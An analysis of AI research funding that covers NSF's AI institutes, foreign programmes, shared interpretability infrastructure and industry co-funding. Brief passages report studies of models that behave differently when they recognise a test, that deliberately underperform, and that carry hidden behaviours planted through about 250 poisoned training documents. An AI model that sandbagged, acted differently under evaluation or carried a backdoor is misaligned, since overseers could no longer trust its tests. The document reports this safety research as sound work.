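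| Call posted | Partners besides NSF | Themes | Planned awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs | **Trustworthy AI**; foundations of machine learning; agriculture; education; molecules; physics | 1 to 6 institutes and about 8 planning grants, $24m–$124m |
| August 2020 | Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation; Accenture, Amazon, Google, Intel | Human-AI interaction; optimisation; research computing; computer networks; dynamic systems; education; biology; agriculture | About 8 institutes, $128m–$160m |
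| October 2021 | Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Education and Homeland Security; National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); IBM | Cybersecurity; neural and cognitive foundations; climate-smart agriculture; decision-making; **Trustworthy AI**; education | 7 institutes, $140m |
| August 2023 | Department of Defense; NIST; Capital One, Intel; Simons Foundation | Astronomy; materials; "Strengthening AI" | 5 institutes, $100m |

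Trustworthy AI appeared in 2019, disappeared in 2020, returned in 2021 and disappeared again in 2023. The wording also changed, which probably mattered as much.

In 2019 NSF described four aspects of trustworthy AI. A system should work reliably, explain its conclusions in terms its users understand, protect the privacy of the personal data it learned from, and avoid socially harmful bias. NSF added that an institute on this theme "should" include a component for studying governance and ethics, which an engineering team could do by adding one philosopher and holding a workshop.

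The 2020 call had no such theme. NSF also shortened its general description of what any institute might study, removing phrases such as "general ethical considerations for AI", which had been an example in 2019. Applicants could still propose ethics research, but they no longer had a reason to lead with it.

NSF set much stricter terms when the theme came back in 2021. Applicants had to cover and integrate the foundations of trust, the building of trustworthy systems, and ethical and societal considerations, so a team could not have met the terms by resubmitting a purely technical proposal. NIST, which paid part of the cost, wanted measures, benchmarks and certification methods from the winner.

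In 2023, the theme closest to trust was Strengthening AI, which covered systems that combine high performance with general adaptability. NSF set applicants three goals: systems had to understand the concepts they use, change their behaviour when even a non-expert corrects them, and act in line with facts, societal expectations and human intentions. Explanation remained only as a possible part of the second goal. Privacy and bias were not among the goals, and NSF no longer required a separate strand on ethics. Interpretability was more prominent under the materials theme, where it was one of five suggested lines of work, but its purpose there had little to do with safety or rights. NSF hoped that scientists who could follow a model's workings might learn new physics from it.

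Rotation is a likelier explanation than politics for the theme's second disappearance. The call came out in August 2023, under President Biden, and none of the other 2021 themes returned either. NSF had also just funded an institute on trustworthy AI. The drawback of rotation is that a researcher who starts a career in AI ethics in the wrong year may wait a long time for the next call.

NSF's process is also slow. It published the 2021 themes that October and expected the winners to start in June 2023. It scheduled interviews with finalists for 28 November to 22 December 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Reviewers were judging plans for trustworthy AI that teams had submitted six months earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Narrow themes go out of date faster than broad ones, which may be why DARPA chose to revise AI Forge's much narrower challenges every six months.

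### Who won under the trust theme

NSF announced the first seven institutes in 2020, at a cost of more than $100m according to the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). NCAR joined one of them, the AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI in Weather, Climate, and Coastal Oceanography (AI2ES), which is based at the University of Oklahoma. None of the six themes concerned weather, so the weather researchers applied under Trustworthy AI.

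AI2ES did work on trustworthy AI. Forecasters have to decide within minutes whether to believe a model's warning, and the institute employed social scientists to study how they do so. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, said that the institute did "a lot of interdisciplinary work" so that forecasters would understand and trust AI products, according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*. But much of the research was on forecasting itself. Riddle (2025) described its work on hail, hurricanes and visibility, and a project that helps rescuers save sea turtles while shortening the time a bay has to close to traffic. NSF's heading for AI2ES, "Improving trustworthy AI by developing AI for weather", fairly describes this combination.

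TRAILS, the institute on AI in law and society that uses participatory design, won under the stricter 2021 wording. It is much closer than the earlier winner to what most people would expect of an institute for trustworthy AI. One winner per call is too few to prove that the wording made the difference. Still, a forecasting institute would have had more trouble meeting the requirement for a strand on ethical and societal considerations, and NSF would have had grounds to reject it.

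### Renewals and the closed competition

In June 2025, NSF emailed Amy McGovern, the director of AI2ES, to say it would not renew the institute. Riddle reported that AI2ES had already received $20m and was expecting another $20m over five years. In July, NSF announced that three institutes from the 2020 group would continue, on machine learning, AI in the classroom and molecules, but did not mention AI2ES. A spokesperson told FedScoop that "additional award actions remain possible, subject to appropriations" but gave no reason for the decision. AI2ES got a year to spend what was left of its first grant.

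NSF has since renewed more institutes. In June 2026 it renewed IAIFI, the physics institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for five more years and raised its funding from $4m to $4.98m a year, according to MIT News. In October it renewed AI-ALOE, the institute for adult learning, as Johnson reported. Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026) also reports a $20m renewal in September for AI4OPT, which works on optimisation. Granted sells grant-writing software, and its headline leaves out the three institutes that NSF renewed in 2025, so its account of the programme warrants some caution.

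The Department of Agriculture funded two of the seven institutes from 2020, both of which work on agriculture. NSF funded the other five and has renewed all but the one that won under Trustworthy AI.

This is probably less bad than it looks. AI2ES also had "climate" in its name when the administration was cutting climate research, and it may have lost to better proposals. NSF left TRAILS in place, though it was a more obvious target for anyone hostile to work on trust and fairness. Without the reviews, we can't rule out the theme, the subject or the quality of the proposal as an explanation.

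Institutes must compete for renewed funding. In May 2025, NSF gave notice of a three-day panel meeting to review another institute, TILOS, for renewal, according to PolicyRisk's *NSF Judges AI Institute's Funding Renewal Fate* (2025). Granted says that outside reviewers may see an institute's annual evaluation reports, and that an institute must apply by the end of October in its fifth year. TRAILS started in May 2023, so on that timetable it would have to apply by the end of October 2027.

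New teams can't currently apply for an institute. In November 2026, NSF's programme page still described only the 2023 call, whose last deadline for full proposals passed in May 2024. A copy of the listing at Granted reads "Not currently accepting proposals". While the competition stays closed, the network can cover only subjects that NSF chose between 2019 and 2023, and it loses one each time a renewal fails. An ethics group outside the network has nowhere to propose a new institute.

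### How much of the money went to trustworthiness and ethics

The share of the institutes' money that has gone to interpretability and AI ethics research depends almost entirely on which institutes one counts.

NSF's usual award was between $16m and $20m. If we assume for simplicity that each of the 29 institutes received a first award of $20m, from NSF or a partner, the total is $580m, excluding renewals.

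Only AI2ES and TRAILS won under the Trustworthy AI theme. Together they account for $40m, or 7%.

A broader count adds institutes whose calls required them to address part of the subject. Applicants under the education theme in 2019 and 2021 had to plan for algorithmic bias and the transparency of their models, and three institutes won awards under those requirements. A fourth, a new institute at Brown University on AI assistants, fits the Strengthening AI theme and its goal of alignment. These additions bring the total to six institutes and $120m, or 21%.

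The most generous count includes any institute that lists such work or won under a theme that covered it. AI-ALOE has an "AI Ethics" page on its website. AI4OPT's second phase includes a strand on responsible AI. MIT News credits IAIFI with insights that can make AI systems more interpretable. The institute on machine learning plans to improve the reliability of models, which NSF counted as an aspect of trustworthiness in 2019. The institute on societal decision-making won under a theme that included explainable decision models. That brings the total to at least 11 institutes and $220m, or 38%.

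| Which institutes count | Institutes | Money | Share of $580m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners under the Trustworthy AI theme | 2 | $40m | 7% |
| Also those told to address bias, transparency or alignment | 6 | $120m | 21% |
| Also those that list related work or whose theme invited it | 11 | $220m | 38% |

All three counts include an institute as if it spent its whole budget on the subject. That can be far from true, as it is for AI-ALOE. Johnson names four research areas for its next five years: scalability, personalisation, the transfer of learning and "whole-person learning". Ethics may come up in all of them, but none is mainly about ethics.

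A better estimate would use spending within each institute, which NSF doesn't publish. If TRAILS spends all its funding on the subject, AI2ES spends half, and the other nine spend a tenth each, the total is $20m + $10m + $18m = $48m, or 8%. If the nine spend a quarter each, it is $75m, or 13%. These fractions are guesses, but any plausible ones give an answer far closer to 7% than to 38%.

The choice of documents also matters. NSF's *AI Institutes Hill Day Booklet* (2023) is convenient for counting because it has an entry for each institute. But it was written for members of Congress and their staff, and institutes have good reason to mention trust when describing themselves to the people who vote on their budgets. Budgets and staff lists would be more reliable.

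The institutes are also only part of NSF's work on AI. At $4m a year each, 29 institutes cost about $116m a year, roughly a sixth of the more than $700m that NSF says it invests annually in the field. NSF also funds some interpretability research through ordinary project grants, which a count of institutes would miss. One $20m round included a project on "interpretable" models of air pollution and a University of Oklahoma project using "explainable deep learning" to study how tornadoes form.

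### Four other designs

Other countries have tried quite different ways of turning the same priorities into grants.

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50m over five years and split its research into two streams. CIFAR, a research charity that also runs much of the national AI strategy, has C$27m for investigator-led research and selects the projects with expert reviewers. The National Research Council, the government's laboratory organisation, carries out research on priorities set by the government, such as cybersecurity and joint testing with other countries.

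CIFAR's early awards included ten small projects and two larger networks with about C$700,000 each. One network is working on AI-generated evidence in court, and the other on language models that treat dialects unequally. The second would have struggled to get funding from Britain's AI Security Institute, where bias is outside the official focus. In Canada, academics could argue that unequal treatment is a safety problem, and reviewers agreed. The directed stream is harder to assess because it has no public list of competitors and winners.

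Norway let applicants for its national AI centres choose their field but required their plans to include research on the consequences of AI for society. In 2023 its government promised at least NOK 1bn over five years for research on AI and digital technology. The Research Council of Norway then invited bids for the centres, with grants of NOK 75m to NOK 200m. International experts assessed the bids, and the council chose six centres in June 2025. One at the University of Oslo studies trustworthy AI, and another, led by the research laboratory Simula, studies sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI. Others include a centre on learning at the University of Bergen and one on creativity at the University of Oslo.

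This design gets social research into every centre, including those on subjects where engineers would not have thought of it, but a centre may do only the minimum. It will be hard to tell whether that has happened in Norway until the centres have reported on a few years of spending.

India made the most use of narrow themes. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7bn (about $1.25bn) over five years. Of this, ₹205m (about $2.5m, or 0.2%) was for "safe and trusted AI". IndiaAI, a body under the electronics and IT ministry, invited proposals on named topics, including explainable AI, bias mitigation, algorithm auditing and machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data). In October 2024 it announced eight projects, each under a different theme.

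The explainable AI award went to the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune and a company, Mindgraph, for work on explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security. This was the only project India supported under a separate explainability heading in that round, and its title also includes privacy and security. The research may well be good, but it is unlikely to help borrowers much if they want to understand why they were refused a loan.

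China treats explainability as a problem in basic science. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of university research, runs a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" next-generation AI methods. The plan covers the principles of deep learning, new methods that are easier to explain and that work across tasks, and the use of those methods in science. For 2022 the foundation planned 25 to 30 smaller grants of about 800,000 yuan each and six to eight larger ones of about 3m yuan each, a total of 38m to 48m yuan (roughly $6m to $7m). Peers review the proposals, and applicants must show how their project serves the plan's overall goals.

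The Chinese plan funds many attempts to answer one hard question, which gives researchers more than one chance to find the right answer. It has no comparable role for lawyers or sociologists.

| Programme | Public money | Who sets the question | Who selects | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR stream | C$27m of C$50m over five years | Researchers, within AI safety | CIFAR with expert reviewers | Ten small projects; networks on court evidence and dialect bias |
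| Canadian AI Safety Institute, government stream | Part of the remaining C$23m | Government | National Research Council | No open competition |
| Norway's AI centres | NOK 75m–200m each | Researchers, with compulsory research on society | Research Council of Norway with international experts | Six centres |
| India's safe and trusted AI calls | ₹205m over five years | Government, by narrow theme | IndiaAI | Eight projects in the first round, one on explainable AI |
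| China's research plan on explainable methods | About 38m–48m yuan planned for 2022 | Funder sets three broad problems, researchers the projects | Natural science foundation with peer reviewers | Grants to individual teams |

The sums cover different periods and kinds of cost, so they aren't a basis for ranking the countries. Britain's Alignment Project falls somewhere between India and China in how tightly the funder defines the research, since the AI Security Institute names the problems precisely but lets researchers choose how to approach them.

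### Narrow themes and open calls

The best argument for themes is that some subjects would otherwise keep losing to others. Machine learning reviewers outnumber reviewers from fields such as legal philosophy, and they tend to recognise a strong proposal more readily in their own field. Under a theme, ethics proposals compete with one another, and the funder has a reason to recruit reviewers who understand them. A theme is also a sign to universities that hiring in the field might lead to funding.

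Themes also let a funder meet a specific need. NIST wanted help measuring trustworthiness, which it probably could not have got from a call open to any subject.

However, a funder can only name subjects it has already thought of. Its staff may be a year or two behind the research, and NSF's timetable adds nearly two more years. If DARPA or NSF had written a narrow theme on sparse autoencoders in mid-2024, the winners might have started work after Google DeepMind had moved its own team away from the technique. In an open call, researchers bear the risk of guessing wrong, but they make different guesses, so some will probably be right.

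Open calls favour universities with large grant offices, which submit more and better-presented proposals, and established fields, which have more of the preliminary results that reviewers like. As a result, a call open to any subject can end up funding the same subjects as the previous one. Affected people rarely write research proposals, so they have even less say in open calls than in themed ones, where they can at least lobby the funder over its list of themes.

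NSF once planned to combine the two. In 2019 it offered planning grants of up to $500,000 for up to two years, on any suitable AI subject, so that teams could form and test ideas. It said later calls might invite institute proposals without a theme. It dropped the planning grants the following year, and none of the three later calls had an open track. Dropping the grants seems a mistake, particularly for small fields. An ethics group that spans law, philosophy and computer science needs time to find out whether its members can work together, and a $500,000 grant is a cheap way to learn that before committing $20m.

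The choice also depends on the budget. A funder with $100m or more can afford several themes and an open track. India's $2.5m, split across eight themes, leaves about $300,000 for each, even if the funder spends it all in one round. A funder with that little money would probably do better to choose two themes and fund several teams in each.

### Relabelled proposals

Once a funder names a theme, researchers describe their existing work in terms of that theme. AI2ES is a mild example, since trust was a real part of its research. A worse example would be a team that adds "explainable" to a proposal on image recognition when its only planned work on explainability is one chart showing which pixels mattered.

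Researchers also relabel their work to drop words that have become unwelcome. Two institutes from the 2023 group had changed their names by 2025, according to AI Institutes, the network's website. The AI Institute for Climate-Land Interactions, Mitigation, Adaptation, Tradeoffs and Economy became the AI Institute for Land, Economy, Agriculture & Forestry. The Institute for Inclusive Intelligent Technologies for Education replaced "Inclusive" with "Innovative", keeping its acronym, INVITE. The new names don't show whether the research changed, so a keyword count could indicate a fall in work on climate and inclusion even if that work continued unchanged.

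Researchers who relabel their work to fit a call defend this as translating it into the funder's terms, which they say are always cruder than the work itself. They add that good science has often won funding by matching current fashions. This defence has some merit, and a funder that punished every stretched description would lose good proposals. But relabelling does harm when the funder then reports the money as spent on the theme.

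Reviewers can catch most of it by asking what the team would do differently without the theme. The AI2ES team could have answered that it would lose its studies of how forecasters use AI, while the image recognition team would lose a chart. A funder can also ask applicants what share of the budget and staff time goes to the theme, and publish the winners' figures. With those figures, the calculation about NSF's institutes would have required addition instead of guesswork.

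### Thin competition

A narrow theme may attract only a few good proposals, particularly in a small country or a young field. In 2021 NSF planned about one award for each theme. Each organisation could lead at most two preliminary proposals across all themes, and each senior researcher could join only one. These rules spread opportunities more widely, but a university with three good ideas had to drop one, and an ethics proposal may have been the easiest to drop.

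Suppose that the best of three proposals on trust scores 70 out of 100, while twenty teams compete on optimisation and the runner-up scores 85. With one award per theme, the funder supports the trust proposal and rejects the optimisation runner-up. In an open call it would do the reverse. Which is better depends on whether the scores are comparable, and they often aren't, because different reviewers gave them. If the country needs research on trust, a second institute on optimisation is no substitute, however well its proposal scored. But if the reviewers thought the trust proposal was weak, the funder will spend $20m over five years on a weak institute, and critics will cite it as evidence against the whole subject.

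Funders can avoid this by setting a minimum standard in advance and keeping the right to make no award. NSF may have done something similar in 2025. It had planned two or more awards for Strengthening AI, but the institute at Brown is the only new one that fits the theme. NSF hasn't explained why, and a shortage of money is at least as likely as a shortage of good proposals. A funder that holds money back should keep it for the same subject and spend part of it on planning grants, or the minimum standard will become a way to drop the theme without announcing it.

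Calls with narrow themes and little money can still attract many applicants. India's second call on safe and trusted AI, which covered subjects such as deepfake detection and stress testing, drew more than 400 proposals, from which IndiaAI chose five. With odds of about one in eighty, the time wasted by unsuccessful applicants is a more serious worry than a lack of competition.

### Ethics scored as an extra

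Many funders ask applicants to address ethics in every proposal but give it too little weight to affect the result. NSF judges all proposals on intellectual merit and on "broader impacts", meaning benefits to society. A plan to study a system's social effects can end up under broader impacts, where reviewers weigh it against summer schools and public lectures, unless the call makes ethics part of the research itself, as an NSF call did in 2021.

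Suppose reviewers give technical quality 90% of the marks and ethics 10%. One team scores 9 out of 10 for technical quality and 3 for ethics, for a total of 8.4. Another scores 8 for both, for a total of 8.0. The first team wins even though the reviewers thought its ethics plan was poor. Ethics would have to carry more than a sixth of the marks to reverse the result, and few technical funders would agree to that.

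A pass mark for ethics works better than a heavier weight. If every proposal must score at least 5, the first team has to improve its plan or lose, and the proposals that pass still compete on technical quality. Engineers may object that a brilliant project could fail because of a badly written section, so a funder can let a team revise that section once before the final decision, as Stanford's panel does with its statements on risk.

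The pass mark is only useful if qualified reviewers apply it. A panel made up only of computer scientists will tend to pass anything that sounds responsible, so at least two reviewers should come from ethics, law or social science, and their scores alone should decide whether a proposal passes. The funder should also write the ethics budget into the terms of the award. Otherwise the winning team can promise to hire a philosopher and a sociologist, then spend their salaries on computing time.

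## Securing models, computing power and outside money

An interpretability team needs computing time and a model whose internals it is allowed to examine, and companies control most of both. National institutes therefore depend on outsiders for interpretability research in a way they don't for most ethics research. Some of those outsiders also help fund the interpretability work.

### What each level of access permits

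Researchers can find out what a system does from its answers alone. In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They sent the same photographs to each company's service and counted the mistakes. Amazon's service was wrong about roughly 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the test, but Raji and Buolamwini hadn't needed its permission or access to its code. Much fairness research works this way, and a lawyer studying how people appeal against refused loans may not need the model at all.

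To learn why a model does something, researchers usually need its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF*, using Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights Meta has published. When they gave the model the words "The truth is the" and raised three of the thousands of numbers in one of its layers, it produced "lie" instead of "truth". Someone who could only type questions into a chatbot could not have discovered that changing three numbers was enough to do this.

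Other questions require studying a company's newest model, preferably before release. One is whether the model behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An outside team could have repeated the experiment on an open model, but it would have learned about that model rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

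In December 2025 AISI published an experiment that helps to show how useful the extra access is. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team used ten methods to try to identify the underperformers. Methods that relied on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising but raised false alarms. Further training worked best, since a single correct demonstration could bring back a hidden ability, but it requires the weights or a company willing to do the training. An institute negotiating for access should therefore ask for permission to train a model as well as inspect it.

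### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Published weights are of little use to a team that can't run the model. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics chips (GPUs) just to load, so it has to run on several linked machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers used. Of the papers since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing would get 25%. Much better open models came out during that period, so a shortage of capable models doesn't fully explain why researchers used weaker ones.

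NSF is funding the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to close this gap. NDIF is a shared service that hosts large open models and lets researchers experiment on them remotely. In 2024, NSF announced a $9m grant to Northeastern University in Boston for NDIF, less than half of its usual award to an AI institute. According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, the agreement lasts four years, and NSF has so far committed $6.2m.

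Suppose a researcher wants to try something like the "truth" experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, which is fifty times as large. On her laptop, she writes a few lines of code with NNsight, NDIF's free software library, to specify the layer, the numbers to change and the results to keep. NNsight converts the code into a graph, which describes each operation and where it connects to the model's own calculations. It then sends the graph to NDIF to run on the model, which is already in memory there, split across several chips. Every chip receives the whole graph and carries out the operations on its share of the model. NDIF sends back only the results she asked to keep, so she doesn't have to download huge files of activations.

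Each researcher's changes to the model last only for her own experiment, so many people can share one copy. Anthropic described an internal system for similar work in 2021, but each user needed a separate copy. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, working remotely was faster than using a university cluster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

In spring 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers that used its service. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* gave a total of more than 110 that June, but it also counted users of NNsight, which can run on a researcher's own machine. The lower number is probably the better guide to demand for the shared models. A conference abstract, *NDIF*, lists some of the research subjects, including how models represent the same concept in several languages and whether they can reason about other people's beliefs. DARPA's and AISI's ways of choosing questions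 tend to give this kind of basic research low priority. A shared service lets researchers pursue it without justifying each experiment to a funder.

NDIF is small for a national facility. In June 2026 it listed one machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips and six machines with four older chips each. At the usual precision, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 of the large machine's 1,128 gigabytes of memory, leaving no room for a second model of that size. The two largest models NDIF listed, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, came out in July 2024 and January 2025. By June 2026, AISI was testing far more recent open models. NSF has paid for a good way to study large models, but it would have to keep buying hardware for researchers to study current ones.

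NDIF also can't give researchers access to the inside of a closed model. Its leader, David Bau, argued in 2024 that secrecy about models ["severely limits scientific progress"]. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a company could run the same software on its own servers. Outsiders could then experiment on a model's activations while the weights stayed with the company.

European researchers have copied the design. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible service at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which 16 researchers tried in a pilot. Dutch institutions have mostly built something simpler. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026) describes one service with two GPUs that can serve about 35 people at once. SURF, the Dutch universities' IT cooperative, is piloting a national service. Services like these mainly provide a model's answers on hardware that the institutions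 trust. That would suit an ethicist with confidential case files, but an interpretability researcher would also need access to the model's internal workings.

### Japan's open national model

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), a publicly funded institute in Tokyo, decided to build its own model and publish the training data as well as the weights, because researchers can't tell from weights alone what a model learned from. In April 2024 NII opened a centre for large language models, supported by an education ministry programme on the transparency and reliability of generative AI. That December the centre released a model with 172 billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch on about 2.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

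Researchers can study how a model acquired an ability if they have its training data and copies saved during training. Tatsuro Inaba and colleagues did this in 2025 with smaller bilingual models from the same project. They used sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had made a lower priority, to compare the models' internal features at different stages of training. The models first learned Japanese and English separately and only later represented the same concept similarly in both languages. Researchers with only the finished models could have found the shared concepts but not the order in which they formed.

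However, a national model is likely to be well behind the best. NII reported that its largest model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests, but GPT-3.5 was already two years old. A model at that level may never show the sophisticated deception that AISI worries about. Such a model is still useful for ethics research, because researchers can trace a biased answer back to the training text that probably caused it. For a country that mainly wants to study deception, inspecting other people's open models is cheaper and probably better.

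### AISI's agreements with companies

AISI relies on agreements for access to closed models. In 2025 it tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before release. That December it signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which promised to share proprietary models and data. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

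AISI also has "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs", according to its *AI Security Institute is hiring a Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. Universities can't buy this access. A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while it works through a problem, and companies often hide it from customers or show only a summary. AISI is using the traces to compare how easily people can monitor different models. A trace is less informative than white-box access because a model can write down one reason and act on another.

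The same advertisement describes experiments on the internals of open-weight models. AISI therefore seems to read the reasoning of closed models and do most of its white-box work on open ones, though its agreements may allow more access than it discloses.

Working with a company hasn't stopped AISI from publishing results that are unwelcome to companies selling language models. In October 2025, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic reported how many malicious documents an attacker would have to slip into a model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough for all of them, although the largest models had learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

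It would help if AISI published the main terms of these voluntary agreements, including how long access lasts, whether it covers weights and activations, and who can delay a publication. Parliament could then judge how much the institute depends on each company.

### Donated computing

AI Forge, DARPA's programme of 15 research challenges, is meant to give universities access to leading AI companies' models and computing power. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, said in a 2026 talk that companies have huge computing power but a narrow focus, while universities have broad interests but little computing power. He asked what a programme joining the two could do with the $3 trillion already spent on AI.

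When DARPA announced the programme in June 2026, it promised "frontier-scale compute, models, and expertise" but didn't give an amount or say whether researchers could look inside the models. For the challenge on causes inside the model, that permission matters more than the number of chips, because a team with a million dollars of credit for a company's chatbot could still study only the chatbot's answers.

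NSF runs a broader scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 projects since 2024 and has over 25 private-sector partners. A public funder would struggle to replace donations on that scale, so it should find out what happens to a three-year project if a company withdraws after the first year.

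### NSF's programmes with Amazon and Open Philanthropy

Some partners give money as well as access. In March 2019, two months after Raji and Buolamwini's audit, NSF and Amazon announced a programme called Fairness in AI. Each would contribute up to $10m over three years. NSF chose the projects by peer review and, according to the call, Amazon would have no role in the selection. Grants were worth up to $1.25m each and covered subjects such as access to justice and decisions by public agencies.

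That year in *Nature*, Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued that NSF was lending its legitimacy to Amazon for a sum equal to about 0.03% of the company's annual research spending, and that public research should be a counterweight to industry. In the partnership's defence, Amazon's money roughly doubled the number of projects on fairness, and NSF's reviewers chose them. Both points are fair, but the programme ended with Amazon's commitment after three rounds of awards, so it did not give the subject a permanent place in NSF's budget.

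For its later safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF instead partnered with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. Both give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three funders planned to spend $20m in all, and the first awards, in 2023, came to $10.9m. NSF again ran the peer review. The call invited methods for interpreting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that tests of its answers would miss, which is very close to AISI's definition of useful interpretability.

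A foundation has no product to protect, but it can still concentrate a field's funding on a few researchers. Open Philanthropy had separately recommended $15.7m for research on AI alignment, and Bau was among the recipients for interpretability. He and five of his co-authors on the NDIF paper also acknowledged the foundation's support. If NSF, AISI and one foundation all favour similar researchers, people with a good idea that these funders dislike have few other places to seek money.

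| Programme | Outside partners | Planned or total funding | Who chose the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI, from 2019 | Amazon | $20m, half from Amazon | NSF, by peer review |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from 2023 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $20m | NSF, by peer review |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | Companies, foundations, investors and other public bodies | £27m | AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board |

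### The Alignment Project's backers and awards

AISI's Alignment Project has the widest range of funders. It started in July 2025 with just over £15m, and its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, ARIA, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 AISI added £12m from a second group, which included Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute. OpenAI gave £5.6m of this, about a fifth of the new £27m total.

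More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first grants. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff judged every application on criteria such as relevance and feasibility, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its plan with a research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. AISI's staff therefore made most of the rejections when they drew up the shortlist.

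OpenAI describes its grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* as paying for more of the projects that had already passed review, without influencing the process. The dates support this, since OpenAI joined months after researchers had applied. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, when AISI published its list of problems, though nothing suggests that either wrote any of it.

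Some of the seven advisers AISI lists for the programme also had ties to companies or grantees. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. Experts in a small field will have such ties, and the advisers may have had no say in individual awards. But AISI announced LawZero's grant without explaining how it had handled the overlap.

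The amount that went to interpretability is harder to establish because AISI has given no breakdown. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that the fund would cover alignment, control and interpretability. AISI has described three of the chosen projects, which concern a system designed to be safe and easier to inspect, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, on a mathematical model of misalignment and on learning people's preferences. None of the five is mainly about a model's internals. Interpretability was one of about a dozen research areas in the call, so an even split would have given it five projects and a little over £2m. AISI publishes the full list of winners and could easily add each project's subject and funding.

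The backers also supply credits for using companies' models and provide cloud computing, which grantees can use to study the internal workings of models with published weights.

A long list of backers does not guarantee that a funding programme will continue. The UK government planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, according to its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely that year, without giving a reason, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

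### Whether industry money changes research

The best evidence that sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed research that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Studies funded by manufacturers had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Standard checks on study quality did not explain the difference, which may come from choices those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. These figures don't transfer directly to most interpretability research, because it doesn't test a sponsor's product, but they are a better warning for an institute that evaluates a partner's model.

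Sponsors' effect on which topics researchers choose is more relevant to setting priorities. Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies of this effect, mostly on health. In 19, researchers compared topics by source of funding, and industry generally favoured work on things it could sell. In seven, researchers used companies' internal documents, which described how companies had promoted lines of research that supported their legal and political positions.

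Research on AI shows a similar pattern, although the studies are weaker. Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six US universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. These findings describe the companies' own research, which may differ from what they pay universities to do. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) studied AI faculty at four leading universities. Among those whose funding they could identify, more than half had received money from large technology companies, but the study did not measure what effect the money had.

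Tania Babina and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating cause and effect. They followed researchers at 22 US universities through sudden cuts in federal funding for their narrow fields. As private money replaced part of the lost funding, the researchers published less, particularly basic research. They also produced more patents, and companies owned a larger share of them. The study covered all sciences and can't separate the effect of gaining private money from that of losing public money. But an institute whose government expects it to find most of its income elsewhere, as the Turing's does, is in a similar position to these researchers.

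### Dependence and safeguards

The studies suggest that a donor's interests matter when someone decides which subjects will have a programme, before any proposals are written. Amazon could prefer a programme on fairness in AI to one on working conditions in warehouses, for example, without reading any proposals. Defenders of co-funding usually point out that donors don't choose the projects. This does guard against favouritism, but peer reviewers can't correct the earlier choice of subjects because they only see proposals written for the programmes that exist.

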